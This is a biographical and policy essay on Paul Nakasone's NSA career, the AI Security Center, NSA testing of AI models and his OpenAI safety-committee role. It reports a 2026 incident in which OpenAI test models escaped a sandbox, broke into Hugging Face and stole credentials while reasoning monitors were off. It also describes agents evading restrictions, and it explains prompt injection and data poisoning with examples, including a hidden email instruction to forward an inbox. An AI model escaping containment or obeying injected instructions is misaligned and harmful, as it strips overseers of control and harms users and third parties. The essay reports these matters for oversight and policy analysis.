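# Paul Nakasone on AI, cybersecurity and national security

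## From Army intelligence to the NSA's AI Security Center (1986 to February 2024)

Paul Nakasone is a retired US Army general who directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and commanded US Cyber Command from May 2018 to February 2024. The NSA collects foreign intelligence from communications and signals, and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command conducts military operations in computer networks. In September 2023 Nakasone announced the AI Security Center, an NSA unit for protecting AI systems from theft, tampering and misuse. In June 2024 he joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He now speaks about AI, hacking and China as both a former intelligence chief and a director of a company with a commercial stake in all three.

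Nakasone grew up in White Bear Lake, Minnesota, and received his commission as a military intelligence officer in 1986. He served in Korea and Iraq, and in Afghanistan he ran intelligence for the NATO-led coalition. In October 2016 he took over Army Cyber Command, the Army's headquarters for network operations, and with it Joint Task Force Ares, which coordinated cyber operations against Islamic State. Two years later he became head of the NSA and Cyber Command. War Room's *Paul Nakasone* (2026), a short biography from the Army War College's journal, notes that his nearly six years there included three national elections and a pandemic.

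One officer leads both the NSA and Cyber Command and holds two smaller posts: chief of the Central Security Service, which ties the NSA to the codebreaking units of the armed forces, and National Manager for the government's national security systems. The main reason for sharing a leader is that Cyber Command relies on the NSA to study foreign networks before it can operate in them. The two organisations also share resources and a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. The drawback is that disrupting an adversary's server can mean losing it as a source of intelligence, and the same person has to weigh both interests. Joshua Rudd, the general who now holds the posts, promised "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026), and gave "unity of effort" as the aim.

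### Persistent engagement

Cyber Command began work in 2010 with a fairly modest job: defend the military's own networks, support commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan, and stand ready in case someone launched a serious attack on American infrastructure. Nakasone (2019), in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations*, called this a "response force" and argued that it had been obsolete since about 2013. (He counted counterterrorism operations among the response force's duties, so it would be a mistake to read his later doctrine as simply Ares on a larger scale.)

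His argument starts from what adversaries were doing. Iran flooded American banks with traffic, North Korea attacked Sony Pictures, China took personnel files from the U.S. government's human resources office, and Russia interfered in elections. Each state took care not to provoke an armed response. Nakasone described such activities as "individually inconsequential" but able, in sum, to shift the balance of power, and a force that waits for one big attack will do nothing to stop them.

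He also had a technical reason. A bridge chosen as a target will probably still be there next month, but a target in cyberspace is usually the state of some data on a machine, and a routine software update can cut off access overnight. Cyber Command therefore had to keep operating to have any options when an order came, because access it had prepared earlier might no longer work.

Under the doctrine that followed, persistent engagement, Cyber Command acts against adversaries continuously and outside US networks instead of waiting for attacks. Its teams work in the foreign networks where hackers prepare their operations. They share what they learn with other agencies, companies and allied governments, who can then block the attack at home. Where the teams have authority, they also disrupt the hackers' servers and tools. Nakasone compared this with a navy, which does not defend a coast by staying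 in port. "If we are only defending in 'blue space,' we have failed," he wrote, using "blue space" to mean America's own networks. While in office, he disclosed such operations against foreign ransomware gangs and against Russian targets connected with the invasion of Ukraine.

In August 2020 he restated the case in *Foreign Affairs* with his adviser Michael Sulmeyer. They wrote that one-off operations "are unlikely to defeat adversaries", as quoted by ExecutiveGov, whereas competing on a recurring basis makes it harder for adversaries to advance their goals. Defense One's *How Cyber Command is taking the fight abroad* (2020) also records his response to concerns about escalation. He said that proactive operations would not lead to all-out war. An essay in War on the Rocks raised the separate question of whether American teams would enter allied networks without the ally's knowledge or consent,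 since hackers often work through machines in friendly countries.

Election defence was the example Nakasone cited most readily. At a hearing on 31 January 2024, in his last week in office, a congressman asked what gave him confidence in the coming presidential vote. "We've done this before, and we've done it successfully before," he replied, naming the 2018, 2020 and 2022 elections. He attributed this to better methods, a wider set of partners that included private companies, and watching "what adversaries are doing outside the United States", according to the transcript, *The CCP Cyber Threat to the American Homeland and National Security* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2024).

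He did not say in that answer how he measured success. Christopher Wray, the FBI director, gave a more concrete example on the same panel. In the autumn of 2020, Iranian hackers carried out an intrusion that achieved less than they wanted people to believe, then based a disinformation campaign on it. Wray and the director of national intelligence announced the operation publicly, which Wray said made it largely ineffective. Nakasone told the committee that the doctrine's tools for imposing costs included publishing what an adversary was doing and working with the Justice Department and the Treasury, as well as operating in networks.

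Nakasone's record on China is less flattering. In 2019 he had predicted that persistence should, over time, make hacking the United States harder. Yet most of the 2024 hearing concerned Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking campaign inside American critical infrastructure that began and grew while the doctrine was in force. According to the committee's senior Democrat, it had been active since 2021. Nakasone could fairly claim that the campaign had been detected. The NSA published an advisory on it in May 2023, and eleven companies put their names to the document. In 2018 he had said that a state's attack on critical infrastructure would be "above the threshold of war"; when reminded of this, he said he would probably put it differently now. Wray had testified that Chinese hackers would outnumber the FBI's cyber staff by at least fifty to one even if the entire staff worked on China. Nakasone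 responded by pointing to partnership with companies, saying, "When we have the private sector, we outnumber them."

### What he said about AI as director

AI came up several times at that hearing, but Nakasone did not raise it himself. Wray said it would strengthen foreign influence operations, which are covert efforts to change what people in another country believe or how they vote. Jen Easterly, who ran the civilian Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), hoped AI might help rewrite insecure old software. Nakasone's opening statement did not mention AI, and he answered a question about elections, deepfakes and AI by discussing methods and partners.

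His fullest public remarks on AI as director came four months earlier, in the speech that announced the AI Security Center. By then the NSA and Cyber Command had each finished a review of how they would use AI, according to Matishak in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*. The finding Nakasone made public was about protecting AI, and he said little about how analysts might use it. He spoke in general terms of "opportunities and challenges" and of a technology that would be "increasingly consequential for national security". NSA officials have since been more specific. In September 2026 the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*.

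He was more direct about adversaries, saying they were "moving quickly to develop and apply their own AI" and that he expected them to start looking for weaknesses in American and allied systems. He did not describe an attack that had already happened. He also warned that the United States should not take its lead in AI for granted. An Associated Press report in Insurance Journal (2023) noted that he singled out the threat from Beijing.

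### The AI Security Center

Nakasone announced the AI Security Center at the National Press Club in Washington on 28 September 2023. He said an NSA study had found a "clear need" to focus on AI security. According to an Associated Press summary, which the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced in *NSA AI Security Center*, the study treated the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Nakasone said the work should fall to the NSA because it was already formally responsible for national security systems and had close ties with the companies that supply the military. The operators of those systems and the companies were both buying and building AI quickly.

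Nakasone placed the AI Security Center inside the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with private industry and foreign partners to protect defence suppliers. The Collaboration Center shares warnings and advice with companies, and the new unit adopted the same approach. It also combined the agency's scattered work on AI security. Defense One's *NSA to stand up AI security center* (2023) gives its tasks in Nakasone's words, which were to draw on foreign intelligence and to contribute to "best practices, guidelines, principles, evaluation methodology, and risk frameworks". The goal was the secure adoption of AI in national security systems and the defence industry. The unit would also help companies understand and counter threats to their intellectual property. Clark (2023), in *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, reported for the Defense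 Department's news service that its partners were to include industry, national laboratories, universities, other intelligence and defence agencies and some foreign governments. Nakasone did not say who would lead it, how large it would be or when it would be fully running.

In the speech, Nakasone defined AI security as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". He did not explain the three verbs, but each corresponds to a known kind of attack.

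Data poisoning is tampering with a system's training data so that it learns the wrong thing. Suppose an air force trains a model to find missile launchers in satellite photographs, and an adversary adds doctored pictures in which every launcher with a certain stripe on its roof is labelled "lorry". The trained model will pass most tests but miss any launcher with that stripe, so the adversary can hide its launchers by painting the stripe on them.

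In a prompt injection attack, someone manipulates what an AI system reads after training so that it does the wrong thing. DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) describes this as crafting inputs that trick a model into unintended or dangerous actions. For example, an officer asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, written in white text on a white background. The assistant treats that text as an instruction it should follow.

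A system reveals the wrong thing when it discloses information it should keep secret. For example, a contractor might train a chatbot on confidential design documents so that engineers can consult it. An outsider with access to the chatbot could ask for a document's opening words, then for each following sentence, until the model has reproduced a page. The categories overlap, since an instruction hidden in an email can also make a system reveal a secret.

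Nakasone also said that foreign actors must not be able to "steal America's innovative AI capabilities". The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Training can cost a developer enormous sums in computing, but the weights are stored as files. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training, and can try to remove the developer's safeguards. A model that behaves exactly as its makers intended can still be stolen, so protecting the weights mostly means guarding computers and the people who can reach them.

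All of this assumes an attacker. Nakasone explained the term through vulnerabilities and "foreign intelligence threats", though "doing the wrong thing" could also describe an AI system that goes astray with no enemy involved.

### What his successors built

Nakasone left office about four months after the announcement, so nearly all of the center's work has taken place under his successors. General Timothy Haugh, who followed him in both posts, said in September 2024 that the center was useful for protecting intellectual property and for "defending those models to ensure that they're being used properly". Clark (2024) reported the remarks in *AI Security Center keeps DOD at cusp of rapidly emerging technology*. The headline was more enthusiastic than the remarks, which stayed close to the 2023 plan.

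By 2026 the center's published work had turned to AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. On 20 May that year it released guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data (NSA, 2026). Three weeks earlier the agency had joined Australia's cyber security centre and others in publishing advice on adopting agents carefully. Both are the kind of best-practice document Nakasone had said the center would produce.

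In the guidance of 20 October, the center, CISA, the Commerce Department's AI testing institute and others set out ten practices for handling "control incidents". The NSA (2026) defines these as cases in which AI agents take significant actions, with real-world effects, that the user did not intend. Its examples, none of which requires a foreign spy, are agents that get round restrictions to reach other systems, move sensitive data, or find and exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. The center has moved from guarding AI against intruders to helping organisations prepare for AI that acts as an intruder. Nakasone did not raise this subject in his speech.

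The October release also used a new name for the center, the Super Intelligence Security Center. The change reflects the vocabulary of President Donald Trump. Croxton (2026) reported in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump had set out to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. Some experts call the new usage "more aspirational than accurate", Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The NSA's website still lists the unit under the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, although Matishak (2026) found in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that a reorganisation of the agency in September 2026 left the Collaboration Center's future unclear.

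### The NSA as a tester of AI models

The largest change since Nakasone's departure is that the NSA now helps judge commercial AI models before their release. As of 2026, it assesses whether a company's model is good enough at hacking to be dangerous. When Nakasone listed "evaluation methodology" among the center's tasks in 2023, the aim was to determine whether an AI system was secure enough for the government to use.

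Civilian officials did this work first. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. The NSA took part as a member of the interagency group on national security risks described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

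The balance changed with Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find so many unknown software vulnerabilities that the company held it back. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI were among the few agencies with access to a preview, while CISA, which is in charge of civilian cyber defence, had none, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). By May the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should test models, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported signs that the White House preferred the intelligence side.

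Trump settled much of this on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs the NSA, the Treasury and CISA to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

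Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who questions how voluntary the program is: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He has a point, because the tests are classified and the order gives a company no way to contest the result, but the label by itself doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Secrecy seems the more serious problem, and it may extend beyond the NSA. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that CAISI had also been told to stop publishing its test results.

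In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* cautioned that his remarks did not establish that companies had begun handing over models under the order. The White House had also told developers that the programme would leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The NSA uses these systems as well as testing them. The same article cites *New York Times* reporting that the agency was trying out Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

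*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on 6 December, suggests that the arrangement has more force in practice than its text provides. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He also reported that officials asked the leading laboratories to pause work on mathematics that might help to break encryption. VandeHei names neither the models nor his sources, and the June order contains no power to reject anything. But the administration has other means of pressure. Earlier in the year, an export-control dispute with Anthropic temporarily cut off parts of the NSA itself from the company's Mythos 5 model.

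The June order gives the decision on covered models to the NSA's director and does not mention the AI Security Center, the unit Nakasone announced. Nakasone is now connected to the testing regime through OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the NSA may label.

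## Joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee (June 2024 to 2026)

OpenAI appointed Nakasone to its board on 13 June 2024, four months after he left government. The company was still recovering from November 2023, when the previous board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of its members left when he returned days later. It had also just disbanded a team that worked on long-term safety. Several former senior employees, including Jan Leike, who had helped to lead that team, accused OpenAI of putting speed before safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* (2024). Nakasone immediately joined the board's new Safety and Security Committee. Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024) presented the committee as a replacement for the disbanded team. The comparison is loose, because the team did research and the committee reviews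 other people's work.

OpenAI (2024) said it chose Nakasone to help protect its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data from increasingly capable hackers, and to advise on using AI to detect and respond to attacks on institutions such as hospitals, schools and banks. Neither reason concerned sales to the armed forces, which critics suspected from the start were a motive.

Nakasone told The Record in March 2025 that OpenAI's was "the only board I really wanted" to join once he had retired, and that he "went after" it because he thought the company mattered to the future of the nation and of democracies. In the same interview, *Gen. Paul Nakasone says China is now our biggest cyber threat*, he said he brings to the committee his experience of running the largest part of the US intelligence community, sitting in meetings with national security leaders in Washington, and managing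 big organisations.

Nakasone's experience is in security and management, not machine learning. In June 2024, some AI safety commentators objected that OpenAI kept appointing eminent people with no technical background in AI. They argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a new model was safe, such directors could not weigh the evidence themselves and would have to choose whom to trust. The objection became weaker two months later, when the machine-learning professor Zico Kolter joined the board, but it still applies to Nakasone.

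### Snowden's charge and the question of user data

Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked NSA documents in 2013, gave the harshest response. "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," he wrote the day after the announcement. He said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth", according to Roytburg (2024) in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*. He did not name the reason, but given his history, he almost certainly meant surveillance.

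Other critics imagined a bargain in which the NSA would get access to ChatGPT conversations, where people discuss their health, work and marriages. In return, OpenAI would get government contracts and some protection from safety regulation.

Critics could point to an article Nakasone published in February 2024, the month he retired, in favour of renewing Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States without individual warrants, and compel American communications companies to help. The collection also includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and civil liberties groups object that officials can then search for an American's messages without a warrant.

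The article shows that Nakasone considers this kind of collection legitimate, but it is not evidence about OpenAI. No public evidence shows that his appointment gave the NSA access to users' data, and Snowden offered no grounds beyond the appointment itself. Nakasone said in the 2025 interview that he had no relationship with the government and was in a cooling-off period.

The lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance, since orders under Section 702 are secret. But the law also weakens Snowden's inference, because where it covers a company's service, the government can demand a foreign target's messages regardless of who sits on the board. A sympathetic director might still matter slightly, for example if the company had to decide whether to fight a legally doubtful order in court. Someone worried about the NSA would probably learn more from OpenAI's rules on keeping and deleting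 conversations than from its list of directors.

Supporters of the appointment focused instead on the threat from state hackers. In their view, OpenAI needed somebody who knew how such hackers work, because it holds so many private conversations as well as files that rival governments would like to steal. Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Axios that Nakasone was a "huge get" and that nobody in the security community was more respected. Warner also valued his knowledge of election security and China. Warner's committee oversees the NSA, so he knew Nakasone's work well but was not a detached observer. Some people in AI safety were also pleased, because they wanted OpenAI to take security more seriously, though they could not tell whether the appointment was more than a gesture.

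### OpenAI's military work

More evidence supports the suspicion about contracts now than in 2024. In January 2024, OpenAI dropped a blanket ban on military use from its rules. Late that year it partnered with Anduril, an American defence company, to combine its AI with Anduril's data on drone threats. In February 2026 it made an agreement covering classified networks, with restrictions on use, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes.

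On 2 November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army Secretary two months earlier, as "Senior Counselor for National Security Modernization". OpenAI said he would advise on how AI can strengthen national and cyber security, particularly among US allies, and help its teams understand what security institutions need. Gwanhoo Lee, who studies information technology at American University, said the appointment was part of a trend of OpenAI hiring senior officials to strengthen its relationship with the government and its business with government agencies. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary*, placed Nakasone's appointment and the Anduril partnership in the same pattern, and reported Lee's concern that Driscoll's role could raise conflicts of interest.

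All this makes it more plausible that OpenAI had a commercial motive for appointing Nakasone, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's actions in 2026 are indirect evidence of what it wanted in 2024, and Driscoll advises the company and its partners, whereas Nakasone is supposed to supervise it. Contracts to supply the military also don't show whether the NSA can read ordinary users' conversations.

They do raise the question of whether Nakasone's committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who have campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, asked the company in September to disclose whether the committee had done so.

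### How the committee got its powers

The board formed the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of safety processes (OpenAI, 2024). Its first members included Bret Taylor, who chaired both the committee and the board, the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and Altman. Five of the company's technical and policy leaders, including its chief scientist and its head of security, also sat on it. Altman was therefore helping to review work he was responsible for as chief executive. The committee also planned to consult outside experts such as Rob Joyce, who had run cybersecurity at the NSA under Nakasone, so OpenAI already had a link to the agency when Nakasone joined in June.

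The review led OpenAI to turn the committee into "an independent Board oversight committee" on 16 September 2024. Kolter chaired it, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members, and Altman and Taylor left the committee. The company's leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations before each major release. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave it the authority, "along with the full board", to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee was also to approve a single set of criteria for launching models. It had already reviewed the safety tests of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

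"Independent" meant that nobody from management sat on the committee. Its members were still directors of the organisation they oversaw, and Altman had a vote on the full board.

OpenAI recapitalised in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which can pay shareholders but must also pursue a stated mission. The Foundation took a 26% stake in the Group and kept the right to appoint and remove its directors. The committee now belongs to the Foundation and oversees safety and security in both organisations, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

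The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices reviewed the deal, obtained written commitments about the committee. The committee may require OpenAI to reduce a risk and, if necessary, to halt a release. On safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). OpenAI would now find those powers harder to take away because it has promised two state governments to respect them.

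The overlap between the boards remains a weakness. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, so Nakasone serves a charity on one board and a company with investors on the other. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to resolve this conflict, but it applies only to "safety and security" decisions, and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it defines the phrase. If the company wanted to release a model before a competitor did, but had not finished testing the model's hacking ability, Nakasone could weigh the revenue lost by waiting if the company classed the decision as a scheduling question, but not if it was a safety decision.

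In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend, and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests new models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his CAISI role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement he is a non-voting observer at the Group. He is therefore the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second such director within a year of the recapitalisation.

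Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that he did not think the industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

Nakasone was still on both boards in June 2026, when OpenAI listed him among the Foundation's independent directors. That month, Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) named him as a committee member. The announcement of Christiano's arrival mentions no departures, so the committee probably has five members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and Christiano.

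### Release testing and the committee's decisions

Nakasone has said little in public about the committee's work. When asked about the ethics of AI in a March 2025 interview, he said that "we have done a very good job" of ensuring that OpenAI's released models were safe and secure, and that the company had tested them well. He thought the company was only beginning to consider other matters, such as the effects of AI on education, medicine and jobs, and its use for harm. He gave no example of a test, or of a model that the committee had questioned. He was also partly responsible for overseeing the work he praised, so his praise should not count for much without details.

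In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, however, he testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, its requests for information or data before a final review had ended up causing a delay. He said that the company had not pushed back.

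This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings, but it gives only the number of decisions. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, what its concerns were, or what position Nakasone took.

A security failure in 2026 raised harder questions in Nakasone's own field. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Not For Private Gain collected the details from OpenAI's accounts and press reports. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers and stealing internal credentials. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed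 its hacking tests three days later. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning were not running on those tests, and a week passed before the company realised that its own models were behind the break-in.

OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident, but not whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. As a part-time director, Nakasone cannot be expected to notice a badly isolated test environment. But he can ask whether staff must report such escapes to the committee and who has the authority to stop a test, which are ordinary questions for someone who has run the NSA. The report casts doubt on whether the committee has the means to pursue the answers, because it found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to support its oversight of the company.

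In August OpenAI slowed the development of its Astra model after internal tests. The company said it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" and would strengthen its safeguards first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It has since released the model. OpenAI attributed the delay to the Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The committee's part in the delay is unknown, though it looks like the kind the committee exists to impose. Not For Private Gain adds that the framework, last revised in April 2025, set no safeguards for a model at the critical level and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had to work out the safeguards for Astra when it already needed them, and it promised to update the framework.

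### His other business interests

Nakasone calls his working life "a portfolio approach". In March 2025 about half his time went to Vanderbilt University, where he is the founding director of a national security institute. He is also a research professor there and an adviser to the chancellor, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). He also served on OpenAI's board, gave public talks and consulted for businesses.

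The interest closest to his OpenAI role is WitnessAI, whose board he joined in December 2024. WitnessAI sells software that lets a company see which AI tools its employees use and stop them from pasting confidential material into a chatbot. WitnessAI (2024) acknowledged his OpenAI seat and said that it did not supply language models itself. It is therefore not a direct competitor, but it has a stake in how much risk businesses see in products like ChatGPT. Axios (2024) reported that Ballistic Ventures, the venture capital firm that incubated WitnessAI, had taken Nakasone on as a strategic adviser that summer. He also hinted then that he would join more boards. He was already on a second board when he said that OpenAI's was the only one he "really wanted", though that may well have been true.

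In August 2025 Nakasone became a strategic adviser to the board of Accrete, an AI company. Intelligence Community News' *Paul Nakasone joins Accrete as strategic board advisor* also listed him as a director of Neuberger Berman's mutual funds. A year later he launched his own national security advisory firm, the Nakasone Group, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Nakasone Unveils National Security Advisory Firm*.

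There is no public sign that any of these interests has affected a decision at OpenAI. But when he urges companies to adopt AI, or to spend more on securing it, he often has a stake in the market he is describing. OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy, so it is hard to tell when he would have to step aside. The company filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public, which would require it to disclose its directors' pay and shareholdings.

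## Does AI help attackers or defenders? Nakasone's changing answer (2024 to 2026)

Nakasone left the NSA in February 2024 "convinced" that AI would be a powerful offensive tool. A year later he said nobody knew which side it would favour. In October 2026 he told a security conference that defenders had the advantage for now. He never explained his first view in much detail, but it fits his 2023 warning that adversaries would use AI to look for weaknesses in American systems.

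### The lesson he drew from the 2024 elections

The 2024 elections changed his mind. In March 2025 he told The Record that AI's defensive capabilities in those elections had been "much better than what the offensive capabilities were". When the interviewer suggested that AI is good at spotting other AI, he agreed that this was something "we've been very effective at". He added that attacks are hard because so many variables affect them, and that AI agents might overcome some of the difficulty. But overall he said "the jury's out", arguing that having an idea is only the start and that it was too early to know which side would put AI to better use.

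Elections are a narrow test, however. The worry in 2024 was mostly about fake text, pictures and voices, which have to reach many voters to have an effect, so defenders get plenty of chances to notice them. Someone breaking into a power company tries to stay hidden, so success against election fakes is only weak evidence that defenders can stop break-ins. Nakasone also gave no example of a defence that had worked, and he had been out of government for nine months when Americans voted. A quiet election could mean that the defences were good, or that foreign governments had not yet tried very hard.

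### GoLaxy and AI-enabled influence operations

In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt, where Nakasone runs a national security institute, released internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two of the researchers, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, described the documents in a *New York Times* essay, *The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025). The documents describe a system that collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals, and writes messages tailored to them, which realistic fake accounts then post. They also refer to campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and show that the company had gathered data on at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans.

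Nakasone sounded more worried about influence operations when he discussed the documents than he had in March. He said AI now allowed operators to produce and deliver propaganda at a speed and scale he had not seen before. The system in the documents would also be harder to detect than the crude fakes of 2024, because a thousand accounts that each write differently to different people leave less of a pattern.

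The documents are much better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do than of what it achieved. They do not show that it ran a campaign against Americans, or that its work in Hong Kong and Taiwan changed anybody's opinion or vote. A company that hopes for government contracts also has reasons to exaggerate its products. GoLaxy told *The New York Times* it had not built a bot network or a tool for psychological profiling, and had done no work on Hong Kong or on elections. It said it relied mainly on open-source data and did not specially collect data on American officials. Relying on open sources is a weak defence, since someone can tailor propaganda to a senator using only the senator's public posts.

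### Five days, six months and 29 minutes

Nakasone often uses numbers to argue that defenders are too slow. They measure different things, and it is easy to mix them up.

Suppose Microsoft publishes a patch for a Windows flaw on a Tuesday. Attackers learn from the patch where the flaw is, and by Sunday they are using it against companies that have not installed the update. This is the five-day figure Nakasone gave in March 2025. That evening, an intruder gets into a receptionist's computer and moves to another machine 29 minutes later (the breakout time). The company takes almost six months to discover the intruder (the dwell time) and another two months to get the intruder out.

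The 29-minute figure comes from CrowdStrike, the security company that introduced breakout time as a measure. Nakasone did not name a source for the five days or the six months. He called the six months an average, which a few intrusions that go unnoticed for years can greatly raise. CrowdStrike's *Vendor Hype Gives New Meaning to the Term “Zero Trust Security”* (2021) defines dwell time as a median, which a few such intrusions would barely change.

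The five-day figure also leaves out zero-days, the flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has disclosed them. Prompt patching doesn't help with these. CrowdStrike (2026), the company's summary of its annual threat report, states that the number of zero-days exploited before disclosure rose by 42% in 2025. The CrowdStrike (2026) press release of the same day instead states that attackers exploited 42% of all vulnerabilities before disclosure. The press release is probably wrong, since CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* also gives the figure as a rise.

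### Why 29 minutes defeats the old rule

At the October 2026 conference Nakasone recalled an "old mantra": one minute to recognise that something has happened, 10 minutes to work out what to do and 60 minutes to do it. "We're well past that," he said, according to Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*. (Otto's article calls the 29 minutes "dwell time", but it is the breakout time.)

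The mantra is CrowdStrike's 1-10-60 rule. CrowdStrike's *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) says the rule was meant to contain an intruder before breakout. While the intruder is confined to one machine, the defender can disconnect and clean that machine. After breakout, the defender has to find out where else the intruder has gone, and may be dealing with stolen passwords that work across the company.

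CrowdStrike's first published average breakout time was 1 hour 58 minutes. A team that followed the rule would finish in 60 minutes, or 71 if the three periods run one after another, with at least 47 minutes to spare. With a breakout time of 29 minutes, the same team finishes 31 or 42 minutes too late. It can still notice and investigate the intrusion in time, since those steps take 10 or 11 minutes together. But it then has only 18 or 19 minutes to contain the intruder, while the rule allows most of an hour.

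Even a team that always finished in 29 minutes would lose to every intruder who was faster than average. The fastest breakout CrowdStrike recorded in 2025 took 27 seconds, less than the rule allows for detecting an intrusion.

The rule was always too slow for the best attackers. Russian state hackers averaged just under 19 minutes in CrowdStrike's 2018 data, and the company warned at the time that some organisations would have to act faster than the rule required. Ordinary criminals now move at close to that speed. CrowdStrike (2024) put their average at 62 minutes in 2023, which left the rule almost no margin, and the average fell to 48 minutes a year later.

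### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Otto reports that Nakasone attributed the shrinking time to AI. Nakasone was right that CrowdStrike's figures were in hours when he took command in 2018, but the history of those figures indicates that AI played a smaller role than he implied.

| Year of intrusions | Average, all attackers | Average, criminals |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 h 58 min | |
| 2018 | about 4 h 30 min | over 9 h |
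| 2019 | 9 h | |
| 2021 (to August) | 2 h 30 min | about 1 h 30 min |
| 2022 | | 84 min |
| 2023 | | 62 min |
| 2024 | | 48 min |
| 2025 | | 29 min |

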